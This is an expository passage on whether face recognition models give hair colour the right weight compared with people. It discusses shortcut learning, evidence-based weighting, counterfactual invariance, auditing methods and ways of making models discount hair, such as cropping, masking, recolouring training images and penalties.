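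The parallel is plausible, because hair colour distinguishes white people better than Black people, and both people and networks could learn this from experience. But the boundary of a face includes the hairline, the jaw and sometimes the background, and the maps do not show which of these the network used. The training photographs also came from different collections: the white faces from a laboratory set of 336 people, photographed with deliberate changes of lighting and expression, and the Black faces from a set of over 10,000 people. Nagpal and colleagues confirmed the difference in accuracy on a third collection, so the choice of collections probably does not explain it. The difference in regions could still partly reflect how the pictures were taken.

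### The same region can contain different features

Abudarham and Yovel found that people give lip thickness much more weight than mouth size, although both occupy the same part of the picture. A person and a network could therefore both concentrate on the mouth while one uses its width and the other uses lip thickness. The same is true of hair, because its colour, length, texture and hairline overlap in the image. A model that uses only the hairline could still recognise someone who has dyed their hair.

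Sun, Teoh and Guerzhoy (2020), in *Salient Facial Features from Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, directly compared the regions of the face that are most important for recognition by people and by a neural network. They retrained AlexNet, a 2012 object-recognition network, to recognise 17 actors, and used a saliency method to find which pixels most supported the right answer. They then asked online workers to draw a box around the most recognisable and distinctive feature of each face, and collected 5,354 responses.

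The workers mostly chose the area around the eyes. The network often used the eyes too, but also forehead wrinkles, laugh lines and other edges. Sun and colleagues then subtracted the average map to find what was unusual about each actor, but still found no consistent match between people and the network.

This is evidence of a difference, but not strong evidence. The network only had to tell 17 people apart, and a wrinkle may be enough for that. The workers reported which feature they considered distinctive, which may not be the one they use to recognise a face. Hair also had little chance to appear in the results. Sun and colleagues cropped the pictures tightly around the face, and their list of labels included the hairline but not hair colour, although workers could add their own.

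Sun and colleagues also write that Daniel Radcliffe's blue eyes set him apart from the other actors. But their saliency map, like others, shows only which region mattered, so the model could have used the shape of his eyes or eyelids rather than his eye colour.

Strehle and colleagues altered photographs of 48 women by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, moving the mouth up or down, or replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's. For each kind of change, they compared two opposite versions of a face, such as one with close-set eyes and one with wide-set eyes. Changes in spacing affected two recent face networks more than new eyes or a new mouth did. Although the networks had different designs and training images, their measures of how much each altered pair differed were closely correlated (0.92).

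This seems to conflict with the Tel Aviv results, in which people gave little weight to the distance between the eyes. The size of the changes may contribute to the difference, but it doesn't fully explain it. An experimenter adjusted the spacing by eye until the change was just noticeable, without a fixed limit, and those changes altered the pixels more than the swapped features did. However, Strehle and colleagues found that the spacing changes had an even larger effect in the networks than in the pixels, while the effect of new features was about the same in both.

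The two sets of experiments are hard to compare. Strehle and colleagues swapped one feature at a time and never changed the hair, whereas the Tel Aviv group replaced whole sets of features. Strehle and colleagues also tested only networks, so people might have reacted strongly to the same changes in spacing. But a network could well respond as people do when the five critical features change together and still give spacing more weight than people do.

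For people too, how important a feature appears can depend on how it is altered. *The role of eyebrows in face recognition* (2003) found that removing the eyebrows from familiar faces had a very large effect on recognition, and suggests that eyebrows may matter at least as much as eyes. In *Facial creation*, which replaced eyebrows with another person's, they were among the least important features. Removal may disrupt recognition for reasons unrelated to identity, because a face without eyebrows looks strange, while a face with somebody else's eyebrows looks normal. If people see replaced features and a network receives blanked-out ones, their results could therefore differ even if they use the same recognition criteria.

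### Whether the people know the faces

Whether a model looks human-like or biased can depend on which people it is compared with. In the earlier example, different hair has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 for a stranger, and 0.53 for a friend who has found the woman's hair the same colour at only 4 of 10 meetings. A model that also uses 0.15 agrees with the stranger but gives hair much more weight than the friend does. Because the friend has more information than the model, this disagreement doesn't show that the model has weighed its own information badly.

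Rosemblaum and colleagues acknowledge that people mostly recognise faces they know, whereas their study, as is usual when developers test networks, used people who were not in the training data. It is fairer to compare such a network with people recognising strangers.

Sun and colleagues had the reverse arrangement. Their network had trained on 85 photographs of each actor, but they did not record whether the workers knew the actors. Ellis and colleagues found that inner features are more useful than outer ones for recognising famous faces, so workers who knew an actor may have had more reason to choose the eyes than workers who didn't. If so, the workers' average answer depends on how many of them knew each actor.

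A network trained on particular people can also behave differently depending on which layer researchers examine. Abudarham and colleagues suggest that the second-to-last layer extracts the critical features from any face, known or unknown, and that the output layer uses them to identify people the network has learned. This fits Blauch and colleagues' finding that familiarity helped a network only at the output. To compare a network with friends of the people pictured, researchers should therefore use the output of a network trained on varied pictures of those same people. They could show the same recoloured photographs to friends and to strangers, then compare the friends' responses with that output and the strangers' responses with the distances between embeddings.

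## When a recognition criterion is rational and when it is a shortcut

A model can give hair a different weight than people do because the model is wrong, because people are wrong, or because the two have different information. Deciding which requires a standard for judging a recognition criterion. At least four standards are plausible: whether the criterion resembles the one people use, whether it weights each feature by how strongly that feature indicates identity, whether its verdict stays the same as long as the person is the same, and whether its grounds can be justified to the person being judged.

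Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found a similar variety of standards in research on "spurious" correlations. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other. Very few of the 65 machine-learning papers in their first round relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a person would use, or could cause harm.

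One of their examples is a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the picture. The token's position differs slightly between hospitals. All four objections apply to the token, so we don't have to choose between them. Hair colour is a harder case because it is relevant to identity, people use it, and it often works.

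### A shortcut is relative to a purpose

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a model could learn by the data they work on. Only some rules fit the training data, fewer also work on new data collected in the same way, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that work on the first two kinds of data but not the third.

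"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position. Rules based on shape, or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), would have done just as well on the original arrangement.

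Geirhos and colleagues accept that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on where someone intends to use it. Treating different hair as near-proof that two images show different people is a good rule for video frames taken a minute apart, but it is a shortcut for passport photographs taken ten years apart.

A rule can also make mistakes without being a shortcut. Even the best possible criterion will reject some people who have dyed their hair.

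### Resembling people

The case for using people as the standard starts with the star and moon example. Many rules fit the training data, and nothing in the data shows which one the developers wanted, but people usually have firm ideas about which rule was intended. People have also learned to recognise faces in more varied conditions than most test collections contain. If an officer has to check a machine's matches, the job is easier when the machine uses cues familiar to people.

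But people's own criterion may be poor. If they give hair too much weight, a model that copies them will too. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine and other safety-critical work, developers may want a system to improve on people.

People may also miss useful cues. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied changes to images that people can barely see but that make a network give the wrong answer. For example, they might slightly alter a picture of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to a whole training set of small pictures in ten categories, choosing the new labels at random, so nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person.

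A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original set and 10% for guessing. In a second version, all pictures from a given category received the same wrong label, so the visible features pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. The patterns that people couldn't see must therefore carry real information about the categories.

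Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a pattern can be useful without being a property of the thing in the picture. A lens flare helps to predict where the light was, but its appearance depends on the lens as well as the light. Buckner calls such patterns artefacts and treats them as a third category alongside signal and noise. Whether a pattern is an artefact can depend on the purpose, since a film director may want the flares. If one camera gives all the training photographs of a woman the same yellowish tint, the tint helps to identify her only in that collection.

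Some of these sensitivities don't reflect useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes changes that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the weaknesses of a particular trained network.

Comparing models with people is still useful as a warning. When a model uses a cue that people don't, researchers should find out whether the cue belongs to the face or to the way the picture was made. Buckner suggests checking whether several methods find the same pattern, and whether intervening on it has the expected effects. But this defence gives up much of the original standard, because resemblance to people then only helps researchers decide what to investigate.

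### Weights that match the evidence

In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis for explaining how people think. The researcher specifies a person's goal and environment, allows for limits on computation, and works out what behaviour would serve the goal best. A face recogniser's goal is to avoid false matches and false non-matches. The relevant facts about its environment include how often people share a hair colour and how often they change it.

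These facts determine the right shift, which is how far the log likelihood ratio should fall when matching hair becomes different hair. In terms of $s$ and $c$, the chances that hair colour matches for one person and for two people, it is

$$w^*=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}-\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

In the invented four-colour population, where $c$ is 0.34, the correct shift is about 2.9 if 90% of people keep their hair colour and 1.1 if 60% do. If these figures are accurate, no other weight for hair gives fewer errors on average.

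The obvious difficulty is that the figures are rarely known and can change. Dyeing may become fashionable, or somebody may change their hair to avoid being recognised. Ilyas and colleagues' definitions make the second problem precise. Let $y$ be 1 for a genuine pair and −1 for an impostor pair, and let $f$ be a numerical feature of the pair $x$. Leaving out a rescaling step, the feature is useful if the first average below is positive, and robustly useful if the second is too:

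$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Here $\delta$ is the most damaging change an opponent is allowed to make. Let $f$ be 1 when the hair colours match and −1 when they differ. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, the first average is $s-c$, which is 0.56 if 90% of people keep their colour. If an opponent can dye anybody's hair, the second average is −1, so hair colour is useful but not robust.

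However, the calculation can include both uncertainty and disguise. In the earlier example, where one in ten genuine pairs involves disguise, the correct shift falls from 2.9 to 2.2. Most travellers are not opponents who always choose the worst possible hair colour, and a system designed as if they were would ignore useful evidence about them.

### A verdict that stays the same when hair changes

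A woman who dyes her hair is still the same person, so it seems reasonable that dye shouldn't affect the verdict. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turns this kind of requirement into a formal condition. If $X(z)$ is the image as it would be with hair colour $z$, a model $g$ is counterfactually invariant to hair colour when

$$g(X(z))=g(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

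Researchers can test this condition by recolouring hair, without knowing how common each colour is or how often people change it. Meeting the condition also protects everyone who dyes their hair, however unusual they are.

The main objection is that such a model discards real evidence. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses restaurant reviews to show that a feature can help predict an answer even when changing the feature wouldn't change the answer. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review doesn't change whether the writer enjoyed the meal, but knowing that the review is about pizza still helps to predict whether they did. Hair colour is informative in the same way. If 90% of people keep their hair colour, someone who compared only hair colour would judge about 78% of pairs correctly,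 given equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs.

Eisenstein warns that correlations like the one with pizza may reverse in other places, which is a good reason to distrust them. He also points out that when the label causes the features, the test becomes whether a feature would change if the label did. Identity influences hair colour, partly through ancestry, and not the other way round. If the woman in the photograph were somebody else, her hair would often be a different colour, so hair colour is not spurious by this version of the test. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* also cautions that a method designed for one causal structure may work badly for another.

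A stricter proposal, which Eisenstein examines and finds unrealistic, treats every individual feature that predicts the label as spurious. The shape of the nose would count as spurious, just like hair colour. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that neither this rule nor invariance is suitable for features on which the right label partly depends. Invariance is also a problem for face recognition because surgery can change a nose and age can change a jaw without changing who someone is, so a model invariant to everything changeable would have little left to use.

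Invariance is also too easy to achieve, because a model that accepts every pair is perfectly invariant. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a second test, for sensitivity, which makes the smallest change that should alter the right answer. For faces, researchers could keep the hair and replace the face with a lookalike's, and a good model should then change its verdict.

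Supporters of invariance can weaken their demand and let hair affect the score, as long as a change of hair alone does not overturn a decision that the rest of the face strongly supports. This is sensible, but it requires deciding what counts as strong support, which again depends on the evidence.

### Grounds that the person could accept

Suppose a passport gate rejects the woman because she is now blonde. She could reasonably object that she is free to dye her hair, and that the rule's errors would mostly affect people who do. Women dye their hair more often than men, so they would face more than their share of these errors. Her objection assumes that a criterion has to be defensible to the people it is used on, including those it gets wrong. This standard is close to the harmfulness objection that Bell and Wang describe.

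A convincing reason may not be the one the model used. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on patterns people can't see, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Insisting on a reason the woman understands could therefore lead to a less accurate model or a misleading explanation.

Operators can justify a face recognition system's rules to a person it assesses without explaining every pattern it uses. They can tell her how much weight the system gives to hair, how often it rejects people who have changed their hair, and how else she can prove her identity. The justification also depends on the consequences, since asking her for a second document is easier to defend than arresting her on the basis of the same score.

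### How the standards conflict over hair

In this example, an invented recogniser scores the face without the hair by a log likelihood ratio. The ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and its mean is 4.5 for genuine pairs and −4.5 for impostor pairs. The recogniser then adds a weight for matching or different hair and accepts the pair if the total is above zero. Half the pairs are genuine, $c$ is 0.34, and hair is independent of the rest of the face. The last row is based on the assumption, also for illustration, that people overuse hair and have a shift of 4.

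| Criterion | Shift for hair | Genuine pairs with changed hair rejected | All errors if 90% keep their colour | All errors if 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hair | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Right if 60% keep their colour | 1.1 | 9.1% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Right if 90% keep their colour | 2.9 | 19% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Copies people | 4.0 | 30% | 5.3% | 9.4% |

If 90% of people keep their hair colour, ignoring hair raises the error rate from 5.1% to 6.7%. If only 60% do so, using the weight that was right for 90% is worse than ignoring hair. Copying people is never the best choice here, and is especially harmful when hair often changes. A shift of 1.1 does fairly well in both settings, so with these numbers it is safer to give hair too little weight than too much. A better recogniser would make fewer errors in every row, and the rows would differ less.

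The best general standard is to give hair the weight that the evidence supports, partly because this explains when the other standards are right. If hair matches no more often between images of one person than between strangers, it should not shift the judgement at all, so invariance is correct. If experience has given people the right weights for a setting, copying those weights is also correct.

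However, the most accurate criterion in the 90% setting rejects 19% of genuine pairs with changed hair, compared with 6.7% for a criterion that ignores hair. Whether fewer errors overall justify rejecting more people who have changed their hair is a moral question. An operator could reasonably accept a somewhat less accurate system to avoid those extra rejections.

### Auditing a model's weight for hair

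To find out whether a model overweights hair, an auditor must first specify the setting, including who the people are, how much time separates the photographs and how good the images are. The auditor then estimates $s$ and $c$ for that setting and calculates the right shift. Finally, the auditor measures the model's actual shift by recolouring hair, with the controls described earlier, and compares the two shifts.

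Suppose the measured shift is 3. The table compares it with the correct shift in four settings, using $s$ and $c$ from the earlier examples.

| Setting | $s$ | $c$ | Right shift | Model overstates the difference by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair seldom changes | 0.90 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Hair often changes | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Hair seldom changes, impostors are lookalikes | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 5 |
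| Hair seldom changes, images often show the wrong colour | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.9 | 8 |

The model gives hair about the right weight in the first setting and far too much in the others. The third row matters for police searches, where the top candidates already resemble the suspect and so more often share the suspect's hair colour.

The estimates of $s$ will be rough, so an auditor should try a range. If 85% to 95% of people keep their hair colour, the right shift is between 2.4 and 3.6, and the model's shift of 3 is acceptable. If only 50% to 70% do, the right shift is between 0.7 and 1.5, and the model overweights hair throughout the range. The auditor can also work backwards from the model's shift. With $c$ at 0.34, a shift of 3 is right if 91% of people keep their colour, and the auditor can ask the operator whether that is realistic.

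The four comparisons assume that the measured shift stays at 3 after the auditor calibrates the scores separately in each setting, but it may change. Where changed hair makes the scores less reliable, calibration will usually reduce the weight of every cue. The shift for hair might then look about right while the rest of the face counts for too little. To detect this, the auditor can measure the shift for a more stable cue, such as the shape of the nose, and check whether it has fallen below what the evidence supports.

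### Four kinds of difference from people

When a model and people give a cue different weights, how much this matters depends on how reliable the cue is where the model is used.

| | Reliable cue | Unreliable cue |
|---|---|---|
| People use it, the model doesn't | The model misses evidence | The model avoids a human mistake |
| The model uses it, people don't | The model has found extra evidence | The model probably uses a shortcut |

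A model that ignores a lasting scar misses evidence that people notice, but it doesn't need to be misled by dyed hair just because people are. A model might also learn to use fine details of skin that people overlook, which would be an advantage if those details last. But if it uses the tint that a particular camera gives to photographs, it will fail when the camera changes.

The same difference can belong in different cells depending on the setting. A model that ignores hair misses evidence when comparing faces seen a minute apart, but may avoid a mistake when they were seen ten years apart. People and models usually give a cue some weight, so it is useful to compare each weight with the right one for the setting.

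The table omits cases in which people and the model agree. If both rely too much on hair, comparing them will show no difference, and only a comparison with the evidence will reveal the error.

### Testing models and people with filtered images

Ilyas and colleagues' results suggest that face models might also use patterns that people can't see. One way to look for them is to break an image down into wave patterns, from low frequencies (coarse patterns, such as the contrast between a face and dark hair) to high frequencies (fine detail). Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, removed one band of frequencies at a time from both images in a pair, had a model score the pair again and measured the change:

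$$h_B=|S-S_B|$$

Here $S$ is the original similarity score and $S_B$ is the score without band $B$. The paper tested two models on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Errors rose faster when the bands with the largest $h_B$ were removed first than when bands were removed in random order, so the measure identifies information that the models need. In the paper's examples, low and middle frequencies mattered most and the highest mattered little.

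This is some evidence that the two models don't depend mainly on very fine patterns that people miss. It doesn't show that they use the right cues, because hair, face shape and lighting all contribute to the low frequencies. Huber and Damer also left the average brightness of each colour channel unchanged, so some information about hair colour remains in the images.

In *Frequency Matters* (2025), Huber, Boutros and Damer applied the method to groups they label African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained one model on all four groups and four others with a different group left out of each. Leaving out African faces reduced accuracy on pairs of African faces from 92.9% to 80.3%. Low frequencies were the most important for every model. In most models they mattered more for African faces than for the others, and the model trained without African faces relied on them even more when comparing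 such faces.

By the evidence standard, the right weight for a cue depends on the population. If 98% of people keep their hair colour, the right shift is 4.6 in the four-colour population but only 1.6 where 95% of people have black hair. Huber and colleagues' assumption that an unbiased model would show no clear differences between groups in the importance of each frequency band is therefore too strong. Such a difference is a reason to investigate further, but the fall in accuracy is much better evidence of a problem. Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that models may behave unusually on filtered images because they were not trained on any.

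Neither study measured how informative each band was, independently of the models, but an experiment on people did make that kind of comparison. Twenty-two young adults learned 10 faces and then told them apart from 20 new ones, in seven views from one profile to the other. Each picture kept only patterns running in roughly one direction. Horizontal patterns include much of the structure of the eyebrows, eyes and mouth.

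The researchers also had simple programs match the same faces pixel by pixel, to measure how much information the patterns in each direction contained. When a program compared faces in the same view, horizontal patterns worked best for frontal faces and vertical ones for profiles. When a program compared faces in different views, horizontal patterns worked best for every view. People did best with horizontal or nearly horizontal patterns in every view. Their results were closest to the same-view program's for frontal faces, and to the different-view program's for faces turned far to the side.

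People therefore seem to prefer information that is both rich in frontal views and stable when the head turns. This preference would be rational if head turns were the main source of variation. The experiment can't show whether people are equally rational about hair, because the researchers removed the hair from the pictures and tested no changes over time. But a study of hair with the same design could measure how much people use hair colour, how well it distinguishes people, and how stable it is over days and years.

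### Signs of a shortcut

The most direct sign of a shortcut is that a model fails more often when the cue changes than a well-weighted criterion would. In the invented example where 60% of people keep their hair colour, the best criterion rejects about 9% of genuine pairs with changed hair. A rate of 10% would not be concerning, but a rate of 30% would.

Giving hair colour too much weight can be a sign of a shortcut even before the model makes any errors. A model with a shift of 3 where the evidence supports 1.1 may still get every pair right on an easy test. But a large weight can be justified. If 99.9% of people keep their hair colour, as they might over a few minutes, the right shift is 7.6.

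A third sign is that the model depends on how the images were collected. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint, and lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. Researchers can check a face model in a similar way by photographing the same people, with the same hair, on two cameras. If pairs of photographs from the same camera score much higher than pairs from different cameras, the model may be using traces of the camera. Researchers can also retrain the model on photographs from another source and see whether the weight for hair changes.

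Collecting more images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large collections still contain opportunities for shortcuts.

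## Ways to make a model discount hair, and their costs

If a model gives hair too much weight, its developers can hide the hair, train on different photographs, penalise the network for keeping information about hair, or compare hair separately. Several of these methods tend to push the weight towards zero, which is too low wherever hair is still some evidence of identity.

### Cropping and masking

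The simplest method is to remove the hair from the picture before the network receives it, either by cropping more tightly or by having a second program find the hair and blank it out. But a tight crop also removes part of the ears and jaw, which change much less than hair does.

*Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) measured the equal error rate of four recognisers on progressively tighter crops. This is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. For EdgeFace-XS, a compact model, it rose from 0.39% with the standard crop to 4.73%, 12.85% and finally 26.71%. The error rates of larger models rose much less, and ArcFace's was only 0.25% at the first tighter crop. The models were presumably trained on standard crops, so part of the increase may come from unfamiliar framing and would disappear with retraining.

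Masking the hair leaves the jaw visible, but only if the second program finds the hair accurately. *Distill and De-bias* (2021) reports that earlier experiments masked hair only in clean frontal pictures, and that the technique fails at extreme head angles. For more varied photographs, the researchers instead hid everything outside an outline of the face, which is a tight crop and has the same drawbacks.

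Masking also removes much more from women's pictures than from men's, because hair usually fills far more of a woman's crop, as *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* found. Masking can reduce gender bias. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that women's apparently higher false non-match rate shrank when the test images showed equal amounts of face. But *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2020) found that leaving out pictures with hair over the forehead made genuine and impostor pairs easier to separate for both sexes without narrowing the gap between men's and women's results.

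Losing the evidence from hair matters most when the face is hard to see. *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2017) used an older type of network to name people in Flickr albums, where many subjects are turned away from the camera. The network was right 83.9% of the time when given the whole head and 74.5% when given only the face. The head crops also included some background, so hair may not account for the whole difference.

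### Training on people whose hair changes

Photographs of the same person taken years apart include more changes of hair. As the ArcFace example showed, these changes increase the training loss when the network relies on hair, so it should learn to give hair less weight.

Oh and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they added networks trained on two more face collections, one of which shows people at various ages, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.3% on an easy test and from 36.5% to 45.5% on one where people's appearance had changed. But the other collection and the extra pictures could also explain the gain.

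A more controlled experiment concerns beards. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, first compared models trained on 120,000, 500,000, 4 million and 12 million images. They tested them on booking photographs of African-American and white men, in pairs where both men were clean-shaven, both had facial hair, or only one did. Their measure of accuracy is

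$$d'=\frac{\bar S_{\text{genuine}}-\bar S_{\text{impostor}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{genuine}}^2+\sigma_{\text{impostor}}^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar S$ is the average similarity score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. A higher $d'$ means that genuine and impostor pairs are easier to tell apart.

More data raised $d'$ for every kind of pair but did not close the gaps. With 12 million images, $d'$ was 11.01 when both men were African-American and bearded, and 7.95 for white men when only one picture showed a beard. But errors can become rare even if a gap in $d'$ persists. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a $d'$ of 5 would mean an equal error rate of about 0.6%, and 7.95 would mean about one error in 28,000. Real scores probably include more extreme values than normal distributions would produce, so the second figure is optimistic.

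Ozturk and colleagues then tested whether a balanced training set would help. They found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven and 12 bearded pictures each. Every training set they built had 12 pictures of each man and the same 60,000 pictures of women. In one series of sets, each man was either always shaven or always bearded. In the other, every man could appear both ways, and models trained on these sets always performed better. Including shaven and bearded pictures of the same man therefore helped more than including shaven and bearded pictures of different men, which supports training on people whose hair changes.

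Ozturk and colleagues also altered training pictures of clean-shaven faces, either by copying another man's beard onto the face or by filling the beard area with random pixel values. The table gives $d'$ for the main results. For the random-pixel results, they altered pictures of both sexes.

| Training pictures of men | African-American, both shaven | African-American, one bearded | African-American, both bearded | White, both shaven | White, one bearded | White, both bearded |
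|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bearded | 5.12 | 5.19 | 5.91 | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |
| Half of each man's bearded | 5.18 | 5.36 | 6.00 | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All shaven | 5.17 | 5.29 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| All shaven, random pixels in 40% | 5.31 | 5.43 | 5.93 | 5.38 | 4.96 | 5.51 |
| All shaven, random pixels in 100% | 5.07 | 5.22 | 5.76 | 5.14 | 4.73 | 5.36 |

For white men, balanced training narrowed the difference between pairs with no beard and pairs with one to 0.34, from 0.59 with all-shaven training. But the range across all six columns stayed at about 1, so Ozturk and colleagues are right that balance doesn't remove the problem. The African-American men more often had only a little facial hair, which may be one reason beards affected the two groups differently.

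Random pixels worked better than copied beards. At 40% they improved all six results, and three of the six exceeded the results from the balanced set. The gains are small, and the figures for altered pictures seem to come from single runs, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

On a larger training set of about 490,000 images, covering the beard and moustache area with random pixels in 20% of images changed $d'$ by at most 0.16. Covering it in every image lowered all six results by between 0.69 and 1.00. Dong and colleagues expected that training on images with masked hair would preserve OuterFace's performance, but this result suggests that masking every image can make a network perform worse. It isn't a direct test of their prediction, because the test images in the beard study were not masked and so looked unlike anything the network had trained on.

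A balanced training set might work better for hair colour than it did for beards, because dye leaves the whole face visible, while no training can recover a chin hidden by a beard. However, $d'$ might not reveal that a network gives hair colour too much weight. If the network subtracts 0.1 from the score of every pair with different hair colours, genuine and impostor scores fall equally and $d'$ stays the same, but more genuine pairs fall below the threshold. A similar study of hair colour would therefore also have to measure how much recolouring shifts the scores.

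Training on old and new photographs may teach the network to discount wrinkles and changes in body weight too, because they accompany changes in hair. The network also learns one average weight for hair, which will be too low for two frames taken a minute apart.

### Recolouring the training photographs

Developers can vary a person's hair without also varying their age by recolouring the hair in existing photographs and keeping the person's identity label. *A Survey on Face Data Augmentation* (2019) describes image generators that produce extra training pictures by changing the colour or shape of hair or adding a fringe.

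The share of pictures they recolour determines what the network learns. Suppose one person's hair colour matches between two training pictures with probability $s_0$, and developers recolour each picture with probability $p$, choosing colours at random in the population's proportions. The match probability becomes

$$s=c+(1-p)^2(s_0-c)$$

because the original relation survives only if neither picture has changed. With $s_0=0.999$ and $c=0.34$, recolouring 8% of the pictures gives an $s$ of 0.9, and recolouring 37% gives 0.6. Recolouring all of them makes $s$ equal to $c$, so the network has no reason to use hair colour at all. The method can therefore set a chosen weight instead of removing the cue, if developers know which $s$ they want.

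Editing the hair in training photographs may fail if the editing leaves traces, because a network could learn to ignore hair that looks edited and still rely on hair in ordinary photographs. Developers should therefore test the result on real photographs of people who have dyed their hair.

### Penalising information about hair

Developers can also change the training objective. He and Wan (2026), in *MSP-ReID*, which concerns recognising people from pictures of the whole body, express the aim in terms of mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. With their term for clothing left out, it is

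$$\max_\theta\;\big[I(Z,Y)-\lambda I(Z,H)\big]$$

where $Z$ is the embedding, $Y$ the identity, $H$ the hairstyle and $\theta$ the network's parameters. A larger $\lambda$ makes it more costly to keep information about hair. He and Wan don't calculate this quantity directly. They train on altered hairstyles and penalise the network for directing attention to hair. Another common approach is to train a classifier to read the unwanted property from the embedding, and to penalise the network when the classifier succeeds.

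However, other features also predict hair colour. If 80% of blond people and 30% of everyone else have light eyes, eye colour alone predicts whether someone is blond with a balanced accuracy of 75%. A strong penalty therefore pushes the network to discard eye colour too, even though it stays the same when someone dyes their hair. This would harm recognition most in groups where hair colour varies along with other features, and only slightly where nearly everyone has black hair.

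Such a penalty also targets how easily a classifier can read hair colour from the embedding, when the problem is how much the score depends on it. The network may learn to store hair colour in a form that the classifier can't read but that still affects the score. A narrower method would penalise the distance between the embeddings of a photograph and a copy with the hair recoloured. Eye colour is the same in both, so the network can keep it. But if the penalty is too strong, the network will still ignore hair completely.

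### What happened with clothing

Researchers have tested similar methods extensively on clothing. In person re-identification, a system matches pictures of the same person taken by different cameras, usually by looking at the whole body. The standard measure is Rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Systems do very well when clothes stay the same, and *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) reports 96.5% on Market1501, a widely used dataset.

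Accuracy falls sharply when people change their clothes. He and Wan compare methods on two collections, PRCC and LTCC. The first row below shows an ordinary method, and the other rows show methods designed for changes of clothing.

| Method | PRCC, standard test | PRCC, clothes changed | LTCC, standard test | LTCC, clothes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB, 2018 | 99.8% | 41.8% | 65.1% | 23.5% |
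| CAL, 2022 | 100% | 55.2% | 74.2% | 40.1% |
| FAIM, 2025 | 100% | 59.8% | 79.5% | 48.2% |
| RLQ, 2025 | 100% | 64.0% | 76.9% | 46.4% |
| He and Wan, 2026 | 100% | 65.1% | 78.7% | 41.6% |

On PRCC, the ordinary method lost 58 percentage points. The best newer result regains 23 of them, about 40% of the loss, though some of that gain may come from generally better networks. Suppressing clothing apparently did not reduce performance on the standard test, but that test is too easy to reveal a small reduction.

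The methods are also hard to use outside the laboratory. *SCORE* (2026) points out that many of them need extra information, such as clothing labels, masks, silhouettes or recordings of people walking. Methods that recolour clothes in the training pictures don't need this information, but their networks lose what they have learned when training continues on new collections. *SAS-VPReID* (2026) warns that methods relying on bodily features may fail in very blurred or distant pictures.

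He and Wan also argue that suppressing one changeable cue can increase reliance on another. Existing methods shift the network's attention from clothes to the head, where it can learn to use hairstyle. Their system therefore adds copies of each training picture with short, medium and long hair. Adding only these copies to CAL raised its accuracy on PRCC with changed clothes from 55.2% to 61.0%. Discouraging attention to hair instead raised it to 57.7%, and combining both methods with partial erasure of clothing raised it to 65.1%. They erase only part of the clothing because clothing also shows body shape.

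The gain from varied hairstyles suggests that CAL relied too much on hair. But the tests didn't separate people whose hair had changed from those whose hair hadn't, and the extra pictures might have helped in other ways. Hair colour changes should also matter less in face recognition than clothing changes do here, because a picture of a face contains much more lasting evidence than a distant picture of a body.

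### Hair as a separate cue

A system can also leave hair out of the main comparison and assess it separately. Jain, Dass and Nandakumar (2004), in *Soft Biometric Traits for Personal Recognition Systems*, proposed combining a main trait, such as a face or fingerprint, with "soft" traits such as height, age and ethnicity. Dantcheva, Elia and Ross, in *What Else Does Your Biometric Data Reveal?*, list hair colour as a soft trait.

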